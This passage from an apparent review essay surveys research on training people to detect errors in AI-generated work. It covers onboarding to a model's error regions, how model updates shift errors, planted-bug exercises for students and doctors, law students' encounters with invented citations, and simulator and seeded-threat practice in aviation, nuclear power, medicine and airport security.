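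The program looks for cases that the description fits badly and requests a better description. In one example, the description first covered highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. Two rounds later, it also included the lack of congestion, which distinguished these roads from the busy city streets outside the region.

In the main experiment, people decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each of the four conditions had 50 people, who judged 20 images each. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

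| | Road images | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with model, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Whether the descriptions caused the gain is less clear. Another group practised with feedback on regions found by a different method, without the descriptions, and reached 80.4% accuracy. The 2.2-point difference between that group and the full onboarding group could easily be due to chance.

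Onboarding made no difference to how well people did on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because GPT-3.5 was so much better at the questions than the people were. Learning that the model is weak at a subject is little help to people who are even weaker at it. GPT-3.5's answers also came with explanations, some of which included a statement that it lacked the information to answer, so people may already have known when to doubt it.

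Both studies measured joint performance on new cases immediately after training. Their results are early. One study used a simulated model, and the other used models that are now several generations old.

### Later work with language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed with GPT-3.5. One possibility was that the model's errors had no teachable pattern. To check, they measured groups of similar questions in two ways. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong.

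In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five error patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A trainee who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would therefore have no warning of almost 89% of its errors. The number of patterns doesn't depend only on a model's age, though, since Claude 3 Opus had four and Claude 3 Sonnet had seven.

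Finding the patterns automatically was harder. Stringham and colleagues rated from 1 to 5 how well generated descriptions matched the known patterns. IntegrAI's average score never exceeded 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often omit something important, so the people in the 2023 experiment may have learned rules too vague to help. A simpler method, which showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored as high as 4.47 but fell below 3 for one model.

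Stringham and colleagues also thought joint accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person can know that a model will fail and still be unable to answer the question. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures. The study had no control group and used the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. People also misapplied the descriptions, and on machine-learning questions their accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 50% to 8%.

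A larger experiment gives some idea of how people respond to errors without such teaching. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used AI to generate diagrams, with errors planted in 10%, 30% or 50% of the output. People noticed how often the AI failed and used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study leaves open whether people easily learn an irregular pattern of failures.

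None of these experiments involved agents that carry out many steps. Knowing that an agent is weak at statistics would help a reviewer decide whether to give it a statistical task, but it would help less with finding the one faulty step in a long piece of work.

### When the model changes

The main objection to onboarding is that a model update can make its lessons wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients, so the doctor trusts it in the cases where she should check it.

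In one experiment, crowd workers played a game in which they accepted or rejected an AI partner's verdicts on whether boxes were defective. The AI's errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update moved the errors to different boxes, workers did worse than they would have with the old version until they had learned the new rule. When the update only removed errors, they did better.

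Recent updates to commercial models have both removed and added errors. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times to avoid mistaking random variation for a change. A change counted only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. Depending on the benchmark and the pair of models, success rates changed reliably on 12% to 24% of questions, always with some rising and others falling. They stayed practically the same on 54% to 80%.

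Lessons about a model may therefore be only partly out of date after an update. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so changes may be less common in easier work. They also tracked individual questions rather than patterns. A rule such as "check its olympiad mathematics" can still hold after an update, even if the model fails on different problems.

Some changes between models would be easy to teach once found. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but a score that ignored surface formatting hardly changed. A reviewer switching to the new model would need to check its formatting more closely.

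The size of a model update doesn't reliably predict how much people must relearn. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, for models that judge search results, minor updates can be more stable than major ones, although this depended on the prompt. But *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that one small update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Across the updates it examined, large declines were almost twice as common for requirements left out of the prompt as for those stated in it. A law firm might therefore miss a change in something it had never thought to ask for.

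Errors can also become too rare or irregular to teach. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that the simplicity and randomness of a model's errors affect how well people understand its abilities. Rare errors can also be too few for trainers to identify a pattern. If a model makes one error in 1,000 cases, a trainer who checks 10,000 will find only about ten errors.

### Relearning the regions automatically

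Supporters of onboarding can reply that software could find the regions again after every update. IntegrAI already automates much of the work, and the record of how people perform without AI remains useful when the model changes. The trainer would still have to run the new model on cases with known answers and, ideally, record when people now rely on it.

Predicting the new errors from the old model's behaviour would take less work, but it seems unreliable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small models whose internal workings can be inspected. The new version got many questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly and had not been uncertain about. Other warning signs helped with some tasks and updates but not with others, and combining them rarely improved on the best one. Users of closed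 commercial models generally cannot compute these signs.

The evidence for automatic relearning is incomplete. IntegrAI found useful regions for one image model, but its descriptions of language models' errors were mediocre. None of these studies taught people about a model, updated it and then taught them again. The workers in Bansal's game did relearn, but they saw the result of every decision immediately, and the associate would not.

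People may be willing to start exploring again when they switch models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that they began to vary their wording much as new users do. This shows that they explored the new model, but not that they learned where it made mistakes.

Developers could also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues trained models with an extra penalty for errors that the previous version had not made, and found that this could often prevent some new errors with little loss of accuracy. An employer that rents a model can only ask the vendor to do this, or delay the update while it retrains its reviewers.

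### Knowing the model and judging the work

Learning where a model errs is different from learning to judge its work. The box game separates the two completely, because Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct answers at random. Players couldn't learn to recognise a defective box, but they improved by learning when to trust the model. Similarly, the 2021 algorithm treats the trainee's own ability at the task as fixed and teaches her only when to use the model.

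People who review translations may need both to know which errors a system tends to make and to be able to recognize them. Somebody who doesn't know the source language could learn that a system often garbles names, but would still struggle to tell whether it had garbled a particular name. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out to examine how knowledge of the source language affects what people learn about a system's errors. It notes that users often detect incomplete or unnatural translations most easily. A fluent translation with the wrong meaning is harder to catch.

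Knowing where the model errs would help the associate most when she chooses which statements to check. If she knows that her tool seldom invents cases but often overstates what courts decided, she can spend her time reading judgments instead of confirming that they exist. She still needs legal knowledge to recognise an overstatement. Knowing where the tool errs could also make her check too little wherever she has learned to trust it. In the road-image experiment, people chose the model's answer for 25.5% of images after onboarding and 16.5% without it. Relying on the model more helped while the lessons were accurate, but it could do harm after the model is updated.

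An employer can find out which kind of learning occurred by testing trainees on the same task with output from a different model, one that errs in different places. If the associate finds more faults than before in those drafts too, without raising more false alarms, she has probably become better at judging legal work. If she improves only on drafts from the tool she trained with, she has probably learned where that tool tends to err.

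## Practice with errors planted in generated text and code

Researchers and teachers have tried exercises in judging automated output with students and doctors, who repaired faulty programs, reviewed generated reports or diagnosed imaginary patients with a chatbot's advice. Only one of the experiments described here compared people who had practised reviewing generated work with people who had not, and counted the errors each group found without help.

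### Repairing code that has already failed its tests

The largest of these exercises took place in 2025 in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, wanted to give beginners a reason to read the code that an AI assistant wrote for them. Current models usually solve beginners' problems correctly, so a student who accepts everything seldom suffers for it. The researchers therefore spoiled the assistant's correct answers before the students saw them:

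1. The student describes a task in ordinary language, and the model GPT-4o-mini writes a program for it.
2. The platform runs the program against tests that the student cannot see. If the program fails, the student receives it unchanged, and the researchers call its fault a natural bug.
3. If the program passes, the platform sends it back to the same model with instructions to plant a realistic bug. The model writes five faulty versions.
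4. The student receives the first version that still runs but fails the tests. If no version qualifies, the student receives the correct program.

The planted bugs were small. In a program that counts negative numbers, for example, the model made the counter go up by two instead of one. Students could edit a program by hand or send a new prompt, but a prompt that produced correct code usually led to another planted bug, so they nearly always had to fix a bug themselves to finish a task.

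Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 attempted at least one of the five tasks. It was a graded take-home assignment, and they needed to solve two tasks for credit. The instructions warned them that the assistant was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The platform did not say whether a bug was natural or planted. This is how often students dealt successfully with a bug in the assistant's first program:

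| Student's first response | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Sent a new prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| All students, including those who did neither | 89.9% | 51.2% |

Pădurean and colleagues call this immediate success, but their definition is generous. An edit counted if the student reached a working program before sending another prompt, even after several attempts. A new prompt counted if the assistant's next program would have passed the tests without any new bug the platform planted in it. Whenever the platform planted a bug, the assistant had already written a correct program and could easily write another, regardless of what the student understood. The 87.7% is therefore weak evidence of the students' skill.

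The figures for edits are more informative, but they don't show that planted bugs are easier to fix in general. The platform planted a bug only when the assistant had first written a correct program, which happened more often on easy tasks. On the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of the first programs had natural bugs, and only 51% of the students who attempted it succeeded. Planted bugs also needed smaller repairs, with a median edit of about four characters, compared with 24 for natural bugs.

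Students responded differently to the two kinds of bug. They edited the code first in 68% of cases after a planted bug, compared with 45% after a natural one. After natural bugs, they more often rewrote their instructions, for example by adding a requirement they had left out. Reviewers at work also have to decide whether to repair a draft or change the request that produced it, and an exercise that mixes both kinds of error lets them practice making that decision.

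It gives much less practice at deciding whether work is faulty. Students learned from the tests that a program had failed and could see a case it got wrong, so they only had to locate and repair the fault. The associate has no test that fails when a draft misdescribes a judgment. The platform also used only planted bugs that the tests could catch. That excludes faults like the attribute dropped from the Linux kernel, which Levin missed although he had tested the change. Students received correct programs in only about 7% of their exchanges with the assistant, so they had few chances to raise a false alarm.

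The study had no control group and no later test. It measured how students behaved during the exercise but not what they learned, so it can't show whether they would recognise new kinds of error. Pădurean and colleagues propose experiments that would compare practice with and without planted bugs and test students afterwards on new problems.

The students thought the exercise was useful. About 52% agreed that they found the bugs easy to locate and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than the assistant's. In written comments, they most often mentioned practice in understanding code and debugging. One compared the exercise to solving chess puzzles, and another valued seeing errors they might never have made themselves. However, the researchers had asked students what benefits they believed the exercise offered, which invited favourable answers.

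Planted errors may give trainees false ideas about the tools they use at work. After a reminder that the mistakes were deliberate, one student speculated that language models in general had learned to give wrong answers because these lead people to send more prompts. Trainers who plant errors should explain afterwards which ones they planted.

### Finding errors without help after practice

Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, did test people afterwards. They randomly assigned 744 third-year undergraduates at a Chinese university to four ways of writing reports, and 639 completed the final test. Each student wrote four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words as graded coursework over four weeks.

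In the first group, an AI model wrote each draft, and the student evaluated it against a marking guide and revised it. In the second, the student wrote the draft and the model evaluated it. In the third, the student wrote the draft, the model revised it, and the student accepted or rejected each change and gave a reason. The fourth group worked without AI.

The researchers then withdrew the AI and gave everybody the same generated report of about 1,200 words, in which they had planted 12 errors. Four were citation errors, including real sources cited for conclusions that did not appear in them. Four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions that the evidence did not support. An error counted as found only if the student explained what was wrong. The students also wrote a report on a new topic without AI.

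| What the AI did during practice | Planted errors found | Score for new report (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the draft | 61.2% | 16.01 |
| Evaluated the student's draft | 52.5% | 14.59 |
| Revised the student's draft | 50.8% | 15.92 |
| Nothing | 51.1% | 14.60 |

Students who had judged whole AI drafts found about 7.3 of the 12 errors, compared with 6.1 for students who had worked without AI, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.70). This is the best evidence here that practice at reviewing generated work improves unaided detection. The drafts came straight from the model, and nobody had planted errors in them or prepared an answer for each verdict, so the exercise was not quite simulated practice. The experiment didn't measure how much planted errors and immediate feedback would have added.

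The group that accepted or rejected individual changes also judged the model's work every week, but found no more errors than students who had not used AI. Fan and Chang suggest this was because the model had already picked out the places that needed attention, so these students never had to search a whole text for faults.

The writing scores are relevant to whether people must learn to produce work before they review it. Students who wrote no first drafts during the four weeks later wrote better reports than students who had done everything themselves. But the first group had revised the AI's drafts, and third-year undergraduates are not beginners at writing, so the result is weaker support for teaching people to review before they have written anything.

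The detection result has several limitations. The test came immediately after the last round of practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. Fan and Chang did not report d′, but they adjusted for false alarms, so the successful group probably didn't do better just by marking more passages. The benefit was similar for all three kinds of planted error. However, the model's practice drafts may already have contained all three, so the test can't show how students would do with a kind of error they had not seen before.

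The results were less clear in a separate task, where students reviewed a sample manuscript. Those who had practised on whole drafts explained its problems better than the other two groups that had used AI, but they were not reliably better at identifying them. Practice may have helped them more with a generated report containing definite errors than with ordinary peer review.

Some students asked the model to do the evaluating for them, which is what the article's title refers to. Those who received AI drafts could consult the model while judging them, and in an average of 28% of their prompts they asked it to make or replace a judgement, as in "just fix it for me". Students who had said before the experiment that they tended to leave judgement to AI did this more often. Across all four groups, each additional point on a five-point scale of that tendency was associated with finding about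 4 percentage points fewer of the planted errors.

A trainer could remove this option by using a form that doesn't let trainees ask the model, like the one in which students ruled on individual changes. That might not be enough to help the students most inclined to delegate, because Fan and Chang found no evidence that handing judgements back to the model explained why those students later wrote worse reports. The trainer also can't rely on trainees to notice the problem, because students' satisfaction with their work had practically no relationship with how many errors they found (a correlation of 0.015).

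### Leaving sound work alone

Translators were correcting machine translations long before generative AI, and they call this work post-editing. Students learn to compare the machine's version with the original, correct errors of meaning, and adjust the amount of editing to the job. A manual for a company's own technicians may only need to be accurate and understandable, while a published brochure should read as though a person wrote it.

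Students also have to learn not to change wording merely because they would have put it differently. Such over-editing wastes the time the machine was supposed to save and can introduce errors into correct sentences. A teacher who looks only at the finished translation may miss it, since a needlessly changed sentence can still be a good translation. It is better to count necessary corrections and unnecessary changes separately, for the same reason that a reviewer's score should include false alarms. The long history of these courses doesn't by itself show that they improve error detection. Testing that would require giving the same drafts to translators with and without the training.

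A count of correct judgments can overstate reviewers' skill, as a classroom exercise in medicine shows. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked 148 final-year medical students in London to judge ten exam answers from GPT-3.5, an older model. Five of the answers were wrong. For the typical question, 61% of those who responded judged the answer correctly, or 56% after the researchers excluded people who gave vague or inaccurate reasons. Guessing would have produced about 50% before that exclusion.

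Averaged across the questions, 71% of the students who responded recognised a wrong answer, but 43% rejected a right one. Treating these averages as one reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates gives a rough sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, lower than that of either trainee in the first section. The estimate partly depends on who was still taking part, because fewer students answered the later questions. But a trainer who had shown them only the wrong answers would have considerably overestimated their ability to review.

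The students received immediate feedback on their verdicts, as they would in a practice environment. The exercise was part of a revision lecture and had no comparison group or later test, so it is unknown whether the feedback helped. The students mostly credited earlier teaching in pathology and classes built around cases and questions. Waldock and colleagues conclude that people need adequate knowledge of a subject before they can appraise a model's answers about it.

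*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which students criticise ChatGPT's answers in their first month of medical school, before any formal teaching on genetic diseases. They all work on the same ten sets of answers, so the instructors can anticipate the criticisms. Each student also gets individual feedback on the references they cite. Beginners can't yet recognise many errors from memory, so they have to look for independent evidence. The exercise may be a good way to teach them to do that, even if it comes too early to teach them to notice subtle faults.

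### Doctors who had already learned about AI

Courses for doctors who already see patients are often more general. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for doctors training in internal medicine, with a short lecture, live use of a language model and a discussion. Participants are asked to check more carefully when an error could do more harm. They also compare the model's outputs, because differences can reveal an error.

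A randomised trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed a much longer course. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 had taken 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

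Doctors who received recommendations without inserted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each of them. MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry describes the errors as subtle, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

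About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages may therefore include doctors who never read the faulty recommendations. If so, the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Doctors without the training might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to give the same faulty recommendations to doctors who had taken it and doctors who hadn't. The training was also largely about language models and how to use them, so the result is not evidence against repeated practice on planted errors.

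Some of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison group received three correct recommendations that the other doctors did not. A group that worked without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings shown during the task. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The trial based the colours on ratings from three other language models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations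 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial measured how well these doctors worked while a kind of automated checker was running. It did not test them without the warnings, so it provides no evidence that they learned to find errors. An employer who wants fewer mistakes right away may reasonably prefer such a tool to a course. But if the three rating models make the same error as ChatGPT, a green light could make a doctor less likely to notice it.

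In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology trainees 15 synthetic breast-imaging cases, with AI estimates of cancer risk that either agreed or conflicted with the case. Like the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviewed, the study compares people at different levels of experience. It did not assign some of them to practise catching bad advice, so it cannot show whether such practice would help.

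### Encounters with false citations among law students

The available evidence for law is a survey of 380 law students in India. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked the students how often they checked AI-generated citations against a verified law report. The 160 students who had repeatedly come across invented cases rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, while the 80 who had never come across one averaged 2.8.

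Encountering false citations may teach law students to check. In the laboratory experiments with AutoCAMS, people who had seen an aid fail checked it more thoroughly. The evidence from the law students is weaker because their encounters with false citations depended partly on their own behaviour, whereas the AutoCAMS researchers decided who would see a failure.

A student usually has to check a citation to discover that it is false. Suppose two students each receive 20 invented cases. One looks up 16 and reports finding false citations repeatedly, while the other looks up none and reports never finding one. Their answers would produce the pattern in the survey even if neither student had changed their habits because of a false citation.

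Other differences between the students could have the same effect. Final-year students may have used AI for more assignments, and so met more false citations, and may also have learned from teachers to look up every case. Conscientious students may check more and remember more of the errors they find. John and colleagues used a convenience sample and questioned the students only once, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish that the encounters came first.

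The survey measured how often students said they checked, not how well they checked. Encounters may make students check more often, but a student could score 5 by confirming that every case exists and still accept the associate's draft. The survey included no drafts to review, so it didn't measure how well students detect errors in new cases or perform at work.

John and colleagues also tested three AI tools on 60 problems in Indian contract law. The tools did worst on the ten problems that involved a 2018 change in the law and related developments, where each got between five and seven right. Meta AI gave wrong verdicts on 19 of the 60 problems and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 every time it was wrong. The researchers had prompted the tools to answer as a senior judge, which may have encouraged that confidence. Still, problems like these could teach trainees to check whether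 a rule is still in force instead of relying on a tool's confidence.

John and colleagues recommend that law schools teach "adversarial legal research", including practical sessions in which students look for invented or outdated law in AI output. A law school could use those sessions to answer the question the survey leaves open. It could randomly assign students to take them in the autumn or the spring, then give both groups the same unfamiliar drafts at Christmas, some faulty and some sound.

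## Simulators and planted tests in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and security

Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and airports have trained people on simulated cases for decades. Much of that training has little to do with reviewing machine output; a surgeon who practises stitches on a model, for example, is learning a movement. The associate's work on a draft is closer to that of a pilot watching an autopilot or a security officer looking at X-ray images, who has to notice that something is wrong.

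### Rules that require recent practice

In the United States, federal rule 10 CFR 55.53 requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep the right to run the reactor. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they return to duty.

These hours count whether or not anything goes wrong. Quiet shifts keep an operator familiar with the control room but give no practice at diagnosing failures. A second rule, 10 CFR 55.59, therefore requires an operating test every year, in which operators perform a sample of tasks such as interpreting instruments and responding to alarms. They also take a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years.

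The same rule lists events that operators have to rehearse, on a simulator where necessary. They must rehearse loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, but other events only every two years, including the failure of a nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the reaction. The last two are the most like reviewing machine output, because the operator has to realise that a reading or an automatic action is wrong. A plant can replace this list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves.

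Plants also have to keep their simulators up to date. If licence applicants practise on a simulator instead of the reactor, the simulator's model must match the plant's most recent fuel load. The plant has to keep testing the simulator and correct any discrepancies. By that standard, a law firm would have to review its practice drafts whenever it changed its drafting tool.

The rule on recent experience for airline pilots is simpler. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who hasn't must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure and one instrument approach to the lowest limit authorised for the airline. The rule doesn't cover practice at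 monitoring the automation between takeoff and landing.

The regulations give no evidence that these amounts of practice are enough. Gan and Gan observe that such rules require a set amount of practice and proficiency tests at fixed intervals. They think the rules should ensure that people can detect a specified share of errors unaided until help arrives. An employer that required ten practice drafts a month would still have to find out whether ten were enough.

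### Practice that nobody counted

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, only two of which had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes they reviewed specified how long pilots had to practise flying manually, and two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

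Pilots could also avoid manual flying during assessments. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a graded mistake. The associate could likewise rely on the citation checker in a test of unaided detection if her firm left it on.

Asking pilots how much they practise would not have solved the problem. In a 2010 study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 experienced pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores for manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard.

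The findings about monitoring are more relevant to reviewers. The monitoring pilot watches the flight path and the automation settings, and cross-checks the other pilot's actions. A 1994 study by accident investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Even so, only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening to pilots call out what they had done or noticed.

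A call-out, like the associate's tick beside a citation, is useful but limited evidence of understanding. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings or departures from the flight path. This would be a test with seeded errors if an instructor introduced those changes deliberately. The auditors recommended that the FAA develop measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The FAA agreed only in part and proposed guidance on pilots' monitoring duties.

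The audit describes the situation in 2016, when airlines still had three years to comply with new rules requiring more manual flying in simulators. It examined oversight and training plans but did not test pilots, so it can't show how many faults they would have missed.

The nuclear regulator checks more directly that training takes place. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, inspectors aim to observe control-room work and requalification training every quarter, although they can defer a visit to suit the plant's schedule. An employer could easily do something similar by having somebody watch a practice session now and then. The observer could see whether trainees open the judgments, but the employer would need a test to find out whether they can tell when a judgment has been misused.

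### Manual and diagnostic skills in medicine

Medicine has far more experiments on simulated practice than the other fields. Many concern deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty, get informative feedback and correct their errors, often until they reach a set standard. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 14 studies of 633 trainees and concluded that simulation with deliberate practice taught clinical skills better than traditional clinical education.

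The average effect was a correlation of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76), which is not directly comparable with effects measured in standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for a training programme.

Four of the 14 studies had no traditionally trained group and compared trainees with their own earlier scores. Those studies show that people improved, but not that they improved more than they would have by training on a hospital ward. In most of the 14, trainees had to keep practising until they met a standard. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the standard, which a hospital could also apply to ordinary training.

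Most of the studies taught procedures, such as keyhole surgery or inserting a catheter into a vein. McGaghie and colleagues caution that their analysis does not cover medical decision-making or judgment under pressure, and that nobody knows whether deliberate practice suits those skills. Two of the studies taught students and junior doctors to identify and interpret heart sounds and murmurs, which is closer to review because the trainee has to tell a faulty sound from a normal one. Both found an advantage over traditional training, and one tested trainees on patients as well as on a computer. These two studies are therefore more encouraging for review training than the surgical ones.

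Virtual patients are computer simulations in which trainees gather information about a patient, suggest a diagnosis and choose a treatment. *Virtual Patient Simulations in Health Professions Education* (Kononowicz, Woodham and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 51 randomised trials of them. Trainees who used virtual patients scored an average of 0.90 standard deviations higher on skills than those taught traditionally (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.32), but only 0.11 higher on knowledge (−0.17 to 0.39). Virtual patients therefore seemed to teach skills better than traditional teaching did, and facts about as well.

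The skills in those trials included clinical reasoning, procedures and teamwork, so the 0.90 is not an estimate for diagnosis alone. Results varied greatly between trials, and Kononowicz and colleagues rated the evidence as generally low quality.

Plackett, Kassianos and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of using virtual patient educational tools*, looked only at medical students' clinical reasoning. Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 11 found a benefit, four found no significant effect and four had mixed results. Most of the studies with a comparison group compared virtual patients with usual teaching with no extra training in reasoning, so a positive result in those studies could mean that any additional lessons on reasoning would have helped.

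Students improved more consistently at tasks tied to particular cases than at general skills. They improved at gathering information, suggesting diagnoses and managing patients in 34 of 47 analyses (72%), compared with three of seven (43%) for applying knowledge, thinking flexibly and solving problems. Seven analyses are too few to establish that the difference is real. Still, it suggests that review training could make the associate good at finding misused bankruptcy cases without making them much better at reading judgments in other areas of law.

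The tools also gave students few cases to learn from, most commonly two or three, although one tool had 48. The review therefore can't show how well people would learn from hundreds of short practice reviews.

### From test scores to patients

Employers ultimately want fewer errors in real work, but the medical evidence on that is thinner. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies that compared simulation with no training. It covered physical simulators, virtual reality and similar equipment, but excluded virtual patients on ordinary computers. The table gives some of the average effects in standard deviations.

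| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 |
| How well trainees performed in a test setting | 426 | 1.09 |
| How well they performed with real patients | 50 | 0.81 |
| Effects on patients | 32 | 0.50 |

The effects get smaller as the measurements get closer to the patient. But the figures come from different studies, and an outcome such as survival depends on much besides the trainee, so the smaller effects don't necessarily mean that trainees failed to carry some of their skill over to the ward.

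The high test scores probably overstate the benefit of simulator training. Trainees usually took the skills test on the simulator they had practised on, and only 109 of the 690 skill measurements (16%) used a different one. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the equipment. About two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group. In the 16 studies that randomly assigned trainees and measured knowledge, the average effect was 0.63, roughly half the average for all the studies that measured knowledge.

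McGaghie and colleagues wrote that skills learned in simulation transfer directly to better patient care, citing fewer catheter infections and fewer injuries to newborns. The studies behind those examples compared patients' outcomes with those of earlier patients, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed. However, *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a more recent review, describes the evidence on deaths, serious illness and hospital complications as limited. Most of that evidence comes from obstetrics and critical care, often from small studies at one site with short follow-up.

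A law firm would have the same difficulty. It could measure the associate's score on practice drafts within a week, but serious errors in court filings may be so rare that years of records would not show whether the training had reduced them.

### Fictitious threats in real bags

Inspecting X-ray images at airport security closely resembles reviewing machine output. Officers look at one image after another, nearly all of harmless bags, and decide which bags need a search.

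Many airports use threat image projection to test these officers during normal work. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the officer raises an alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious, and the officer inspects the bag again without it. If the officer clears the bag, the software alerts them to the missed threat. The airport records both results.

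Officers therefore get immediate feedback on known errors among real cases, which ordinary screening seldom provides. The projected threats are a form of seeded error, but officers encounter them in live work rather than a separate practice environment. The method suits X-ray images because the software can remove the fictitious threat at once. A law firm that planted false citations in live motions would need an equally reliable way to remove them before filing.

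To judge an officer's skill, the airport also has to count false alarms, as it would for any reviewer. These are harder to score than missed threats because a search can be reasonable even if the bag is harmless.

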